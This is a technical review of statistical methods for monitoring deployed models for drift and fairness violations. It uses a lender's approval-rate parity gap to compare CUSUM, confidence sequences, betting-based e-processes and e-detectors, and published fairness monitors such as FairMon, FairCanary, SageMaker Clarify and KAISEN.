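In the test, the monitor raised false alarms on 14 of 90 drift-free streams, or 16% (95% interval 9% to 25%). Counting ten streams together is stricter than a 30% limit on single streams, which may explain why the rate was so far below 30%. The 90 streams were random versions of one source, so they are weaker evidence than 90 separate deployments would be. The 30% limit is also looser than the lender's standards. A 30% chance of a false alarm in 19,000 decisions corresponds to an ARL of about 53,000, whereas the lender's detectors have a 2% chance over the same number of decisions.

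Replay assumes that future traffic without drift will resemble the recorded period. In the same experiment, this assumption failed badly for another monitor Sandoval and Topcu tested, which counted the classifier's low-confidence decisions. These made up 6.1% of items in the calibration period and 7.3% of later drift-free traffic. This 1.2-point difference was enough to trigger a false alarm on all 90 streams. With a much stricter limit of 5%, replay set a higher threshold, and the number of streams with false alarms fell to 8.

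A lender that measures its normal gap from a reference window faces the same risk. Measured over 30 days, the gap has a standard error of 0.0125. If the measured value is too low by that amount, the error will affect CUSUM like a small permanent shift, and the ARL will fall from 990,000 decisions to about 255,000. A longer reference window reduces the error. Drawing a new plausible value for each group of simulated streams, as Sandoval and Topcu do, accounts for the error without reducing it.

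### Linked decisions and seasonal cycles

All the formulas in this section assume that scores are independent. In the earlier example of brokers who send applicants in batches, the correlation within batches made the variance of the average 1.9 times as large. If the lender ignores this, its threshold of 3.5 standard errors is really only 2.5. For the 2,860-decision window, the time between false alarms falls from 5.4 years to less than five months. CUSUM's ARL falls even more sharply, from 990,000 decisions to about 46,000, or three months.

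In *Detecting changes in dynamic events over networks*, Li, Xie and colleagues (2016) observe that traditional detectors usually produce many false alarms on real network data, where one event often triggers others. They also note that each alarm uses resources because someone has to diagnose it.

If the lender can estimate the true variance of its daily or weekly averages, it can substitute that for σ² in the formulas. It can also predict each day's score from the days before and monitor only the prediction errors. *Reaction times of monitoring schemes for ARMA time series* (2015) analyses CUSUM detectors applied to such errors. Replaying whole days preserves the correlation between decisions made on the same day. Drawing single decisions at random would remove that correlation and make the threshold too low. If brokers' batches arrive over several days, the lender should draw whole weeks.

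Seasonal cycles are harder to deal with, because they are real changes that the operator expects. Suppose the lender's gap rises by 0.03 for three months every summer, as different people apply for loans, and then returns to zero. The CUSUM designed for a gap of 0.10 takes about 51,000 decisions on average to detect this smaller gap, and the lender makes about 45,000 decisions each summer. The lender would therefore get an alarm in roughly half of all summers, although it had calculated one false alarm every 5.4 years from the formula. Replaying spring traffic would also underestimate the false alarm rate.

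The usual remedy is to subtract the expected cycle first. For example, Noonan looks for pressure tests on floating oil rigs, where waves make the pressure rise and fall in a nearly regular pattern. Once that pattern is removed, a moving sum can locate the tests. Waves repeat within seconds, so there is plenty of data to learn their pattern. A lender sees only one summer a year, so it would need several years of records from a stable model to learn its seasonal pattern equally well. Until then, it could compare each summer with the previous one, but chance errors in both would affect the result.

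## How can false alarms be limited when the monitor never stops?

Suppose the lender tests its parity gap once a week at the 5% level, using only that week's decisions. If the true gap stays at zero, each test has a 5% chance of a false alarm. The chance of at least one false alarm in n weeks is 1 − 0.95ⁿ, which is 51% after 14 weeks and 93% after a year, and approaches 100% if the lender never stops testing.

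Testing all the decisions since launch makes false alarms accumulate more slowly but doesn't stop them. The chance of a false alarm is about 14% after five evenly spaced tests, 19% after ten and 37% after 100. Each time the data grow tenfold, the new decisions outweigh the old ones, so the result is nearly independent of the earlier one. A sliding window produces more false alarms because it discards old decisions altogether. If the lender checks after every decision and raises an alarm at 1.96 standard errors in either direction, the earlier formula for moving averages implies a false alarm roughly every four or five windows.

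One remedy is to make each test stricter than the last, so that the error probabilities add up to 5%. In *Auditing Fairness by Betting*, Chugg, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues (2023) tried a version that starts at a level of 2.5% and halves it with each test. By the 52nd week, a lender using this rule would need a gap 8.6 standard errors from zero to raise an alarm. If the nth test instead used a level of 5%/[n(n + 1)], the levels would still add up to 5%, but the lender would need a gap of 4.3 standard errors that week.

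### Pointwise and uniform guarantees

A pointwise guarantee limits the chance of error at any one time chosen in advance. A uniform guarantee limits the chance of an error at any time at all. Cano and colleagues give a margin of each kind for a single rate that never changes, such as one group's approval rate. After t decisions, with an error limit of δ, the margins are:

- Pointwise margin = √[ln(2/δ)/(2t)]
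- Uniform margin = √[1.1 × (2 ln(π ln t/√6) + ln(2/δ))/t]

After 10,000 decisions, a 95% confidence interval for the rate has a margin of error of 0.014 if it only has to hold for one check, and 0.031 if it has to hold at every check. A lender that checks after every decision can't rely on the narrower interval, because it will almost surely miss the true rate at some point.

Intervals with a uniform guarantee form a confidence sequence. *Confidence Horizons* (2026) points out that a confidence sequence differs formally from ordinary confidence intervals by having the words "for all t" inside the probability statement. Howard, Ramdas and colleagues (2018), in *Time-uniform, nonparametric, nonasymptotic confidence sequences*, construct sequences whose widths shrink to zero as data accumulate, so a uniform guarantee doesn't require permanently wide intervals.

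It can also cost much less than the two margins above suggest. A standard alternative, the normal mixture, is narrowest relative to the pointwise margin around a sample size that the operator chooses in advance:

- Normal mixture margin = √[(t + ρ) × ln((t + ρ)/(ρδ²))]/(2t)

Setting ρ to 1,250 suits a sample of about 10,000:

| Decisions | Pointwise | Uniform, Cano and colleagues | Uniform, normal mixture |
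|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.043 | 0.094 | 0.061 |
| 10,000 | 0.014 | 0.031 | 0.015 |
| 100,000 | 0.0043 | 0.0100 | 0.0051 |

At 10,000 decisions, the mixture is only about 12% wider than the pointwise margin. It is weaker in early readings, and below about 300 decisions it is wider than the bound from Cano and colleagues. The first row matters most for the lender's parity gap, because only 1,000 of 10,000 decisions are about group B.

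All three margins describe an average since launch, so detecting a late change calls for a measure of evidence that can start afresh.

### A bet against parity

Chugg and colleagues imagine a sceptic who bets that a model treats two groups differently. She starts with a wealth of 1. In each round, she sees one decision from each group, and her wealth is multiplied by:

- 1 + λ × (decision in group A − decision in group B)

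An approval counts as 1 and a refusal as 0. The stake λ lies between −1 and 1, and she has to choose it before she sees the decisions. With λ = 0.2, five rounds might go like this:

| Round | Group A | Group B | Multiplier | Wealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Approved | Refused | 1.2 | 1.20 |
| 2 | Refused | Refused | 1 | 1.20 |
| 3 | Refused | Approved | 0.8 | 0.96 |
| 4 | Approved | Refused | 1.2 | 1.15 |
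| 5 | Approved | Refused | 1.2 | 1.38 |

If both approval rates are 30%, she gains 20% in 21% of rounds and loses 20% in another 21%, so her expected wealth stays at 1. If group B's rate falls to 20%, she wins in 24% of rounds and loses in 14%, and her expected wealth grows by 2% a round.

The wealth of a sceptic who bets against parity is an e-process, a running measure of evidence whose expected value is at most 1 whenever she stops, as long as parity holds. The monitor raises an alarm when her wealth reaches 1/α, which is 20 for an error limit of 5%. By Ville's inequality, the chance of ever raising a false alarm is at most α. If more than 5% of sceptics could reach 20 and stop betting, their wealth alone would put the average above 1, which fair bets don't allow.

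The lender can reduce the noise by comparing each group B applicant with the average of nine group A applicants, so that each round uses ten decisions. For a gap of 0.10, a stake of about 0.42 is then close to the best. The sceptic's wealth typically grows by 2.3% a round and reaches 20 after about 130 rounds, or less than three days. With single pairs, it would take about 225 rounds at the best stake.

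No one knows the best stake in advance, so Chugg and colleagues start it at zero and adjust it after each round with a learning rule called the online Newton step. They prove that the expected time to an alarm is at most proportional to (1/Δ²) × ln[1/(Δ²α)], where Δ is the size of the gap. Halving the gap slightly more than quadruples this bound.

This test allows approval rates to change. If both groups' rates rise by the same amount every summer, the bet is still fair. Linked decisions are a bigger problem. In the earlier example of brokers' batches, a sceptic who sees the lender refuse the first few group B applicants in a batch can predict more refusals and profit even under parity. The lender can prevent this by treating each batch as one round.

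The sceptic can also bet against a tolerated level instead of exact parity. For a tolerance of ε, Chugg and colleagues split her money between two games:

- 1 + λ × (decision in A − decision in B − ε)
- 1 + λ × (decision in B − decision in A − ε)

Each game starts with its own wealth of 1, and the alarm threshold doubles to 2/α. The stakes here must never be negative, because a negative stake would increase the wealth whenever the gap was safely within the tolerance. Chugg and colleagues' stated range for λ includes negative values, so anyone who implements the test should restrict λ to nonnegative values.

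A tolerance ε lengthens the test because only the part of the gap above ε counts as evidence. With a tolerance of 0.10, detecting a true gap of 0.12 takes about 25 times as long as detecting a gap of 0.10 with no tolerance. *Sequential Fairness Auditing with Limited Output Access* (2026) tests the same kind of hypothesis, but on cases drawn at random from a fixed pool, where the model's treatment of the groups can't drift.

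### Why a late change takes longer to notice

Fair bets keep a sceptic's expected wealth at 1, but a typical sceptic loses money. For example, a gain of 20% followed by a loss of 20% leaves 1.2 × 0.8 = 0.96 of the starting wealth. The average stays at 1 only because a few lucky sceptics become very rich.

With a fixed stake of 0.42 in the ten-decision rounds, the sceptic's typical wealth shrinks by about 2.3% a round while parity holds. After 200 such days, or 10,000 rounds, it is about 10⁻¹⁰³. If group B's approval rate then falls to 20%, she has to win back all of that loss before her wealth can reach 20, which takes about another 207 days.

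A learning rule loses less because it keeps the stake near zero during quiet periods, but new evidence must then outweigh thousands of quiet rounds before the rule raises the stake again. Chugg and colleagues prove a bound on the alarm time for drift that begins at round n, and conclude from it that the test adapts as quickly as if the drift had begun at launch. However, the bound covers the total time since launch and holds only up to a constant factor, so a delay that grew in proportion to the quiet period would still satisfy it.

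Liu, Prinster and Orabona (2026), in *Monitoring for Shifts at Unknown Times*, measured this effect in conformal martingales, which are e-processes for detecting a change in any numerical score. A conformal p-value is the rank of a new score among earlier ones, rescaled to between 0 and 1. If nothing has changed, every rank is equally likely, so a bet that the ranks will be high or low is fair.

The standard version ranks each score among all scores so far. After a change, scores of the new kind build up in the comparison group and gradually stop looking unusual. A conditional version avoids this by ranking each score against a fixed reference set. It also subtracts a small penalty from every bet to allow for errors in that set.

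In simulations where the data's average rose by one standard deviation, the conditional version took a median of 24 rounds to detect the change when it came at the start. When the change came after 4,000 stable rounds, detection took 216 rounds, nine times as long. The conditional version used the same learning rule as Chugg and colleagues' test, so a parity monitor like theirs probably has a similar weakness, though the factor would differ.

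### Starting a new bet at every round

Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo (2022), in *E-detectors*, deal with late changes by starting a new e-process at every round. A bet that starts just after a change has no old losses to recover. The simplest e-detector adds up the wealth of all these bets, and it needs only one number in memory:

- New total = (old total + 1) × this round's multiplier

If the total is 3 and the next multiplier is 1.2, the new total is (3 + 1) × 1.2 = 4.8. A multiplier of 0.8 would give 3.2.

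Raising an alarm when the total reaches 1/α guarantees an average run length (ARL) of at least 1/α rounds. The lender puts in one unit of money per round, and fair bets can't add to that on average, so the expected total at the time of an alarm is at most the expected number of rounds until then. The total at an alarm is at least 1/α, so the expected number of rounds must also be at least 1/α.

An ARL of 990,000 decisions, as in the earlier CUSUM examples, equals 99,000 rounds, so the lender needs a threshold of 99,000. With the stake of 0.42, the e-detector would take about 3,200 decisions to detect a gap of 0.10. CUSUM took at most 3,110 on average, so the e-detector's guarantee adds almost no delay here. The guarantee also doesn't rely on a normal approximation for the scores.

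Shin and colleagues also define a CUSUM-style version, which takes the largest of the bets instead of their sum. With the same threshold of 1/α, the sum always raises an alarm at least as early as the maximum, so they recommend the sum when no better threshold is available.

The average of several e-detectors is also an e-detector. If the lender doesn't know the size of the gap, it could therefore average three, with stakes of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.4, and keep the threshold at 99,000. At worst, the average is a third of the largest of the three, which would delay detection of a 0.10 gap by about a day.

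Shin and colleagues demonstrated an e-detector on the point margins of a basketball team, the Cleveland Cavaliers, from 2010 to 2018. They assumed only that no margin exceeded 80 points, and set the ARL to at least 1,000 games. The e-detector detected an improvement during the 2014–15 season, after LeBron James had returned to the team.

Parity is a convenient hypothesis because it fixes the expected difference at zero. A lender that wants to detect a change from its usual gap of, say, 0.04 has to estimate that gap, and an error in the estimate biases the bets. In *Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting*, Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues (2026) replace the unknown average with one from a calibration set and prove that the ARL guarantee holds in the limit as that set grows. In their experiments on text and images, 30 calibration cases were enough, but 30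 applicants are too few to estimate a parity gap to within a few percentage points.

### Fewer false alarms, or probably none

An ARL guarantee limits how often false alarms occur, but a monitor that runs long enough will still raise one. Some operators want a stricter guarantee, such as a 5% limit on the chance of ever raising a false alarm.

An e-detector can limit the chance of ever raising a false alarm if its bets share a single unit of starting money instead of each receiving a new unit. *When Your Model Stops Working* (Farran, 2026) gives the bet that starts at round s a share of 1/[s(s + 1)], and these shares add up to 1. The combined wealth is then an e-process, so raising an alarm when it reaches 20 keeps the chance of ever raising a false one below 5%. However, later bets start with less money. The bet that starts at round 10,000 gets about a hundred-millionth of the unit and would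 have to grow about two-billion-fold to trigger an alarm on its own.

The table compares the three approaches for the lender when a gap of 0.10 opens after 200 quiet days. All three use the stake of 0.42.

| Method | Guarantee | Typical delay |
|---|---|---|
| One bet since launch | At most a 5% chance of ever raising a false alarm | 207 days |
| New bets that share one unit | At most a 5% chance of ever raising a false alarm | 15 days |
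| New bets with one unit each | ARL of at least 5.4 years | 6 days |

A wealth requirement of two billion adds only about two weeks because wealth grows exponentially after a change. Liu and colleagues use shares that shrink more slowly, at a rate close to 1/s, which would cut the lender's 15 days to about 11. In their simulations, the delay grew by only 2.2 to 3.8 rounds each time the quiet period became 2.7 times as long. In a test where corrupted photographs followed 8,000 clean ones, their detector had a median delay of 51 rounds, compared with 245 for the older conditional version.

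Liu and colleagues prove that if a detector caps its probability of ever raising a false alarm, its detection delay must grow at least logarithmically with the time of the change, even when the data distributions before and after the change are known exactly. The delay need not grow this way if the detector guarantees only its average run length (ARL).

For routine monitoring, where someone investigates each alarm and restarts the detector, the ARL is the more useful guarantee. A limit on the probability of ever raising a false alarm suits alarms with serious consequences, such as withdrawing a model. That limit covers only one uninterrupted run. If the lender restarts the monitor with a new 5% limit after each of 20 model updates, it could expect up to one false alarm in total.

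### Tests of speed and false alarms

*Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) shows how often a monitor without such guarantees can raise false alarms. Many companies use one language model as a judge to score another model's answers, and an update to the judge can change the scores. Li had the judge repeatedly re-score a fixed set of answers that people had already rated, and looked for drift in the difference between the judge's scores and the human ratings. A common method, a z-test on a rolling window repeated at the 5% level after every new score, raised false alarms on 75% of drift-free streams in one dataset and 67% in another, even though each stream had only about 240 scores. An e-process with a 10% limit on false alarms raised them on 3% of drift-free streams in both datasets.

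The e-process was slower than the z-test to detect a switch to a slightly more lenient judge model, with median delays of 498 items in the first dataset and 555 in the second, compared with 130 and 168. But the z-test's speed is hard to trust, since 16 of its 60 alarms in the first dataset and 10 of 60 in the second came before the switch. Li also tried the Page-Hinkley test, a relative of CUSUM, with a threshold set on drift-free streams. It kept false alarms to 8% and 3% but detected the switch in only 8% and 40% of runs, while the e-process detected it in 97% and 83%. These results are for text scores, and the false-alarm rates for a parity gap would depend on the window and the number of readings.

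Chugg and colleagues found the same pattern when they audited models on credit, census and insurance data. Repeating an ordinary test without a correction sometimes gave a false-alarm rate above 50%. Correcting for this by halving the significance level with each test usually took longer to detect unfairness than the betting method did.

Farran's results are less favourable to e-processes. PITMonitor, Farran's detector, checks whether a model's predicted probabilities keep the same relationship to actual outcomes. Farran compared it with ADWIN and other detectors on 10,000 simulated streams, with a change after 2,500 observations in each:

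| Change | PITMonitor, mean delay | ADWIN, mean delay |
|---|---|---|
| Sudden, affecting all inputs | 77 | 27 |
| Gradual, affecting all inputs | 189 | 27 |
| Local at first, then spreading in steps | 1,919 | 115 |

ADWIN also raised false alarms before the change on fewer streams, 0.9% compared with 3.8% for PITMonitor. It was better on both measures in this benchmark, although its guarantee is only pointwise. PITMonitor eventually detected the change in every stream where it hadn't already raised a false alarm.

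PITMonitor probably took long to detect local changes because the change was weak at first, bets that started late had small shares, and new values are ranked among all earlier ones, which makes the signal fade. A lender that needs to notice problems in a small group of applicants should therefore not assume that a uniform guarantee comes with good sensitivity, which depends heavily on what the detector bets on.

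### Sharing the error budget

Operators often run many monitors at once. If the lender tracks 20 groups and gives each a 5% chance of ever raising a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm could be as high as 64% if the groups are independent, and could be higher if they are dependent.

The Bonferroni correction divides the budget equally, giving each of K monitors α/K. Each of the lender's e-processes would then have to reach 400 instead of 20. Since wealth grows exponentially, this doubles the time needed to detect a change present at launch. For e-detectors with the earlier ARL, the threshold would rise from 99,000 to about 2 million, which lengthens the delay by about 40%. Averaging the 20 e-detectors and keeping the original threshold is slightly better, because evidence from several groups then adds up.

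The correction works however the monitors are related, which is useful because an applicant can belong to several groups and the same decision can enter several metrics. But it wastes part of the budget when monitors overlap heavily, because two metrics that nearly always move together use two shares for what is almost one test.

Dividing the data among subgroups usually delays detection more than dividing the false-alarm budget does. With group B split into eight equal subgroups, as in the earlier example, detecting the same gap in one of them takes about eight times as long, even before any correction. If all eight subgroups are affected equally, monitoring group B as a whole is much better.

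The opposite holds if only one subgroup is affected. A 10-point fall in its approval rate lowers group B's overall rate by just 1.25 points. Because the evidence from each decision grows with the square of the gap, the combined monitor gathers evidence at about an eighth of the rate of a monitor for that subgroup alone, even though it receives eight times as many decisions. Li's experiments included a fall in quality confined to one topic. A monitor that pooled all topics never detected it at any of the three sampling rates tested, while separate monitors for each topic detected it at all three, even though they shared the error budget.

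Li instead pooled all topics when looking for changes in the judge, reasoning that an update to the judge would probably affect every topic. A lender can apply the same reasoning. A fault in a shared data feed should show up in a pooled monitor, while a problem with one broker or branch calls for a separate monitor for that broker or branch.

The lender could also split its 5% budget unequally, reserving half for the overall gap between groups A and B and dividing the rest equally among 19 other monitors. The main monitor would need to reach 40, which adds less than a day to its delay in detecting a gap of 0.10. Each of the others would need to reach 760. The lender has to choose the shares before it sees the data, because moving the budget towards whichever group already looks worst would invalidate the guarantee.

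When a lender monitors hundreds of features, a few false alarms may be acceptable if most alarms are real. Dolin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health*, suggest controlling the false discovery rate, the expected share of alarms that are false. They mention SAFFRON, which handles a continuing series of tests, and e-BH, which works with e-processes. Under e-BH, the lender ranks its K monitors by current wealth, finds the largest k for which the top k all have at least K/(kα), and raises alarms for those k. With 20 monitors and a 5% limit (α = 0.05), a single alarm needs a wealth of 400, but four monitors can raise alarms together if each has reached 100.

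This makes e-BH more sensitive than Bonferroni when a change affects many features at once, but no more sensitive when it affects only one. It also allows more false alarms in total when there are many real changes. That may be reasonable for screening input features, but a lender would probably want a stricter limit on false parity alarms if they could lead it to withdraw a model.

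## How do monitors built for fairness work, and how well have they done in tests?

The detectors in the previous sections can run on any stream of numbers. Researchers and companies have also built monitors specifically for fairness, which compute the difference between groups and report it as decisions come in. There is little evidence on how well these monitors work. Two of the tests below used real decisions, one from court records and one from app store content moderation. In the rest, researchers simulated the decisions or introduced the change themselves.

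### Intervals that update after every decision

Runtime monitoring means checking a system while it runs, instead of proving beforehand that it will behave correctly. Thomas Henzinger and colleagues at the Institute of Science and Technology Austria have applied it to fairness. Their monitors observe each applicant's group and the decision, plus the outcome if the fairness measure requires it, but need no access to the model. After each decision, the monitor outputs an interval that should contain the measure's true value with a chosen probability, such as 95%.

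The calculation depends on how the system is allowed to change. Cano and colleagues, who survey this work, note that no single monitor gives valid intervals for every possible system. They cover these cases:

| Assumption | At the lender | What the monitor must know |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed rates | Each group's approval rate never changes | Nothing more |
| Observed Markov chain | What happens next depends only on the current state, such as the applicant's group and credit score | The state at each step |
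| Hidden Markov chain | The same, but the monitor sees only part of the state | How quickly the system forgets its past |
| Additive change | Each event shifts a group's average by a known amount | The size of each shift |

For fixed rates, the monitor takes a running average and adds one of the margins from the previous section.

*Monitoring of Static Fairness* (Henzinger, Karimi and colleagues, 2025) models a lender as an observed Markov chain. One state gives an applicant's group and credit score, from 1 to 4, and the next state is an approval or a refusal. The monitor can therefore compare the groups' approval rates at the same credit score. Because events in the chain depend on one another, the monitor converts them into independent readings whose expected value is the quantity being measured. It then calculates a margin of error much as it would for a fixed rate.

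Monitoring is harder when the system has hidden states. Cano and colleagues give the example of two coins, one that lands heads 90% of the time and one that lands heads 10% of the time. Someone tosses the same coin for a long time before switching to the other. Half of all tosses are heads in the long run, but a monitor that assumed a fixed rate would report a strong bias with high confidence.

The hidden-state monitor avoids this error by widening its margin according to the mixing time τ, which is roughly the number of steps until the system's starting state has little effect on its current state. For a single rate, the margin is 3√τ times the fixed-rate margin. If τ is 100 decisions, the margin is 30 times as wide, so after 10,000 decisions it would be 0.41 instead of 0.014, which is too wide to be useful.

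The additive monitor comes from Henzinger, Karimi and colleagues (2023), in *Runtime Monitoring of Dynamic Fairness Properties*. It is meant for cases where decisions change the people they affect. In its lending example, a repaid loan raises the borrower's credit score by one point and a default lowers it by one. In a group of 1,000 people, one repayment therefore raises the average score by 0.001. The monitor tracks the gap between the groups' average scores, which it estimates like this:

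1. It subtracts from each observed score the change that had built up in the group's average by that time.
2. It averages the results, which gives an estimate of the group's average at the start.
3. It adds back the total change so far.

The monitor can keep using old observations, whereas a sliding window discards them. After 1,000 applicants from a group, the margin of error for that group's average is about 9% of the score range, however much the average has moved.

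Henzinger and colleagues tested the monitor on simulated loans under two lending policies. One policy only maximized profit, and the other also approved equal shares of the people in each group who would repay. The monitor's intervals followed the true gap in credit scores, and each update took about three microseconds. The profit-only policy was fairer in the long run, as measured by that gap.

### Assumptions that live traffic breaks

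Any drift in approval rates breaks the assumption that they are fixed. Suppose the lender's approval rate for group B falls from 30% to 20% after 10,000 decisions about the group. After another 1,500 decisions, the running average is 28.7%, with a pointwise interval of 27.4% to 30.0% and a uniform interval of 25.8% to 31.6%. Both intervals are valid for the average since launch, but they lie well above the current rate of 20%.

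A Markov chain allows decisions to depend on one another, but the probabilities of moving between states have to stay constant. They would change if a large employer closed and its former workers applied for loans with lower incomes. The version with hidden states also assumes that the system has settled into its long-run pattern. Henzinger and colleagues argue that this holds once a system has been running for a long time. A lender that retrains its model or enters a new market would have to wait for the system to settle again.

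The additive monitor requires a formula for how each event changes the population. A lender might know how a repayment affects a credit score, but it has no such formula for a recession. Henzinger and colleagues also assume that the lender grants a loan and learns whether it was repaid in the same step, which they acknowledge is a simplification.

For a lender, the fixed-rate interval on a recent window is probably the most practical of these, because the rate only has to be stable within that window. With 30 days of data, the interval's pointwise margin for group B's approval rate would be about 3.5 percentage points.

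### Fairness rules in RTLola

RTLola is a language for writing monitors. Its user declares input streams, such as each applicant's group and decision, and defines output streams computed from them, such as approval rates. A trigger then raises an alarm whenever a stated condition is true. Baumeister, Finkbeiner and colleagues (2026), in *FairMon*, add operators for probabilities and a live display. With those operators, the lender could write its parity rule like this:

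```
trigger @1d abs(approved.prob(given: group_a, over: 30d)
              - approved.prob(given: group_b, over: 30d)) > 0.10
```

Once a day, the monitor calculates each group's approval rate over the last 30 days and raises an alarm if the two differ by more than 10 percentage points. Without `abs`, the rule would detect only gaps that disadvantage group B. Optional settings pull the rates towards an expected value, as in the smoothing described earlier.

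The trigger compares the measured gap with the limit and takes no account of uncertainty. Its error rate therefore depends on how many decisions the window holds:

| Window | Decisions about group B | Chance of exceeding 0.10 when the true gap is zero |
|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 50 | 1 in 7 |
| 2 days | 100 | 1 in 26 |
| 7 days | 350 | 1 in 9,000 |

If volume fell from 500 to 200 decisions a day, the chance of a false alarm with the seven-day window would rise to about 1 in 70, even with the same rule. The trigger also misses real violations. When the true gap is 0.12, a two-day reading stays below the limit about three times in ten.

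### Court records and app-store moderation

COMPAS is a tool that US courts have used to predict whether defendants will reoffend. The news organization ProPublica had already found large differences between COMPAS's error rates for Black and white defendants. Baumeister and colleagues replayed the COMPAS records through an RTLola monitor in 2025, and used them again to test FairMon. Among people who reoffended within two years, the monitor compares the share of each group that COMPAS had rated as high risk. It raises an alarm if the shares differ by more than 10 percentage points.

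The 2025 rule starts each group with 100 imaginary reoffenders, half of them rated high risk, so that the first few real cases can't trigger an alarm. FairMon's new operators shortened the rule from 30 lines to 13. The monitor flagged violations, which confirms only that it can find a large disparity investigators already knew about. The test doesn't measure how quickly the monitor would detect a change.

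The second set of real decisions comes from Google Play. The EU's Digital Services Act requires large platforms to report their moderation decisions to a public database. Baumeister and colleagues used FairMon to calculate the daily share of Google Play's decisions that were automated in December 2025 for each language. The share stayed above 90% all month for Italian and English but varied widely for German, often falling below 80% on weekdays and approaching 100% at weekends.

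They suggest that Google Play may have too few fluent moderators in some languages. That explanation fits the German figures poorly, because German content received more human review than Italian or English content. The weekend pattern may mean that the people who review German content work Monday to Friday.

The paper gives no daily counts by language, so it is hard to tell how much of the variation is chance. If there were only 20 German decisions a day and the true share were 90%, the daily figure would fall below 80% about one day in 23. With several hundred decisions a day, this would almost never happen. The weekend effect is probably real, because random variation wouldn't follow the calendar. The appendix prints the COMPAS rule where the language rule should be, which makes the calculation harder to check.

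These figures measure how Google Play made its decisions, not whether the decisions were right. A monitor that compared German with English on a Wednesday and again on a Sunday could also produce opposite results, which is another reason to use windows of whole weeks.

### FairCanary's comparison of scores

Approval rates depend on where the lender sets its threshold. Ghosh, Shanbhag and Wilson (2022), in *FairCanary*, compare the model's scores instead, using a measure called quantile demographic disparity (QDD). The monitor sorts each group by score and divides it into equal bins, such as tenths. For each bin b:

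- QDD = average score in bin b of group 1 − average score in bin b of group 2

QDD compares the lowest-scoring tenth of one group with the lowest-scoring tenth of the other. At the lender, it would change if some group B applicants' scores slipped from 0.90 to 0.85, even though they would all still be above the approval threshold of 0.80. That could be an early warning, or an alarm about a change that never affects anyone's loan.

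Ghosh and colleagues tested FairCanary on a made-up model that predicts starting salaries. They generated 20,000 job seekers a day for three days, half of them women. On the second day they introduced a bug that recorded every woman with a postgraduate degree as having only a first degree, which lowered her predicted salary by $20,000. QDD went from $156 to −$8,677, and returned to its normal range when the bug was gone. The drop is puzzlingly large, because only 20% of job seekers had a postgraduate degree under the paper's settings, so women's average predicted salary should have fallen by about $4,000.

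They then checked whether ordinary parity measures would have caught the bug, counting a salary above some threshold as the favourable outcome. They set the alarm at a gap of 0.20 or a ratio below 0.8. The last column applies the standard error formula from earlier to 10,000 men and 10,000 women:

| Salary threshold | Women's rate below men's by | Ratio | Gap in standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|
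| $50,000 | 0.006 | 0.99 | 3.7 |
| $100,000 | 0.083 | 0.85 | 12 |
| $200,000 | 0.010 | 0.66 | 4.7 |

Only the ratio at $200,000 crossed its limit. The other ratios missed the bug mainly because their limits were fixed, although Ghosh and colleagues take the result as evidence for QDD. With this much data, a test for any change in the parity gap would have caught the bug at all three thresholds. The experiment also used a single bin, which reduces QDD to the difference between two averages, so it provides little evidence about the value of comparing quantiles. Operators must choose FairCanary's number of bins and alarm sensitivity themselves, and the paper doesn't measure false alarms.

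### Amazon's rule and a CUSUM on the parity gap

Amazon's SageMaker Clarify, the bias-monitoring tool described in the first section, accounts for uncertainty by issuing an alert only when a window's whole confidence interval lies outside the allowed range. According to AWS, it sets the width of that interval from the spread of bootstrap results. Customers can view graphs and export reports in SageMaker Studio and receive alerts through Amazon's CloudWatch service. The documentation gives no detection or false-alarm rates.

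Clarify checks each window separately, so a gap slightly above the limit can go unnoticed for weeks. Narla instead proposes a CUSUM, which adds up each reading's excess over 0.11 and raises an alarm when the total passes 0.1.

Narla tested this in September 2026 on 21 combinations of a model and a dataset. The datasets were real but the drift was simulated. Each model first received a correction meant to reduce its parity gap, and the gap then moved in a straight line 60% of the way back to its original size. The results were:

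- Nine models triggered an alarm within two readings of deployment, because the correction had never brought their gap below 0.1.
- Five met the limit at first and triggered an alarm seven or eight readings into the shift. All five used the same law-school data.
- Seven never triggered an alarm. In one of them, the gap rose from 0.010 to about 0.13, but the simulation ended before the total reached 0.1.

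The alarm times seem to follow from arithmetic alone. In one law-school model, the gap rose from 0.030 to 0.223. If it rose in ten equal steps, the total would pass 0.1 at the seventh step, as Narla found. The simulation therefore shows that the rule works as designed, but not how well it works with noisy readings.

For the lender, noise would make a large difference. The next table estimates how many two-day readings each rule would need, on average, before an alarm. It assumes a 95% interval for Clarify and an allowed range of −0.1 to 0.1:

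| True gap | AWS rule | Narla's CUSUM |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 25 | 23 |
| 0.12 | 10 | 8 |
| 0.15 | 3.5 | 3 |

With these settings, CUSUM is only slightly faster. Both rules would also raise an alarm about every seven weeks if the gap stayed at exactly 0.10, the conventional limit. Gaps near a limit are a problem for other methods too. *Sequential Fairness Auditing with Limited Output Access* reports that audits of a fixed model often ended without a verdict when its gap was close to the tolerance.

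### KAISEN and the problem of a short baseline

Roy, Girmachew and Chavan (2026), in *KAISEN*, tested CUSUM on noisy data and counted its errors. They simulated three patient cohorts for each of 16 disease-prediction tasks, for a total of 48 runs. The monitor compared patients who were uninsured or on Medicaid (the US public program for people with low incomes) with patients who had commercial insurance. In each window of 1,200 patients, it measured the departure from equalized odds as the larger of two gaps between the groups, the gap in true positive rates or the gap in false positive rates.

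The first eight windows of each run served as the baseline. After that, CUSUM added up how far each reading exceeded the baseline average, minus a slack of 0.005. At window 20, the researchers began to suppress correct positive predictions for the disadvantaged group, so that the model missed more of its sick patients. They tried alarm thresholds of four, six and eight times σ, the standard deviation of the baseline readings:

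| Threshold | Shifts detected | Average delay, in windows | False alarms | Runs with a false alarm | ARL, in windows |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4σ | 41 of 48 | 1.5 | 59 | 11 | 10 |
| 6σ | 40 of 48 | 2.5 | 27 | 5 | 21 |
| 8σ | 38 of 48 | 2.9 | 11 | 3 | 52 |

Raising the threshold from 4σ to 8σ cut false alarms to a fifth, but the monitor missed three more shifts and took about twice as long to detect the shifts it caught. The average delays leave out the missed shifts, so they understate the delay. At 6σ, the model made predictions for about 3,000 more patients on average before a successful alarm, although the median was one window, or 1,200 patients.

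The average run length (ARL) of 21 windows at 6σ is misleading because the false alarms were concentrated in a few runs. All 27 came from five of the 16 runs in one of the three simulated cohorts. Those five runs had 60 drift-free windows in total, so they averaged about one false alarm every two windows, while the other 43 runs had no false alarms.

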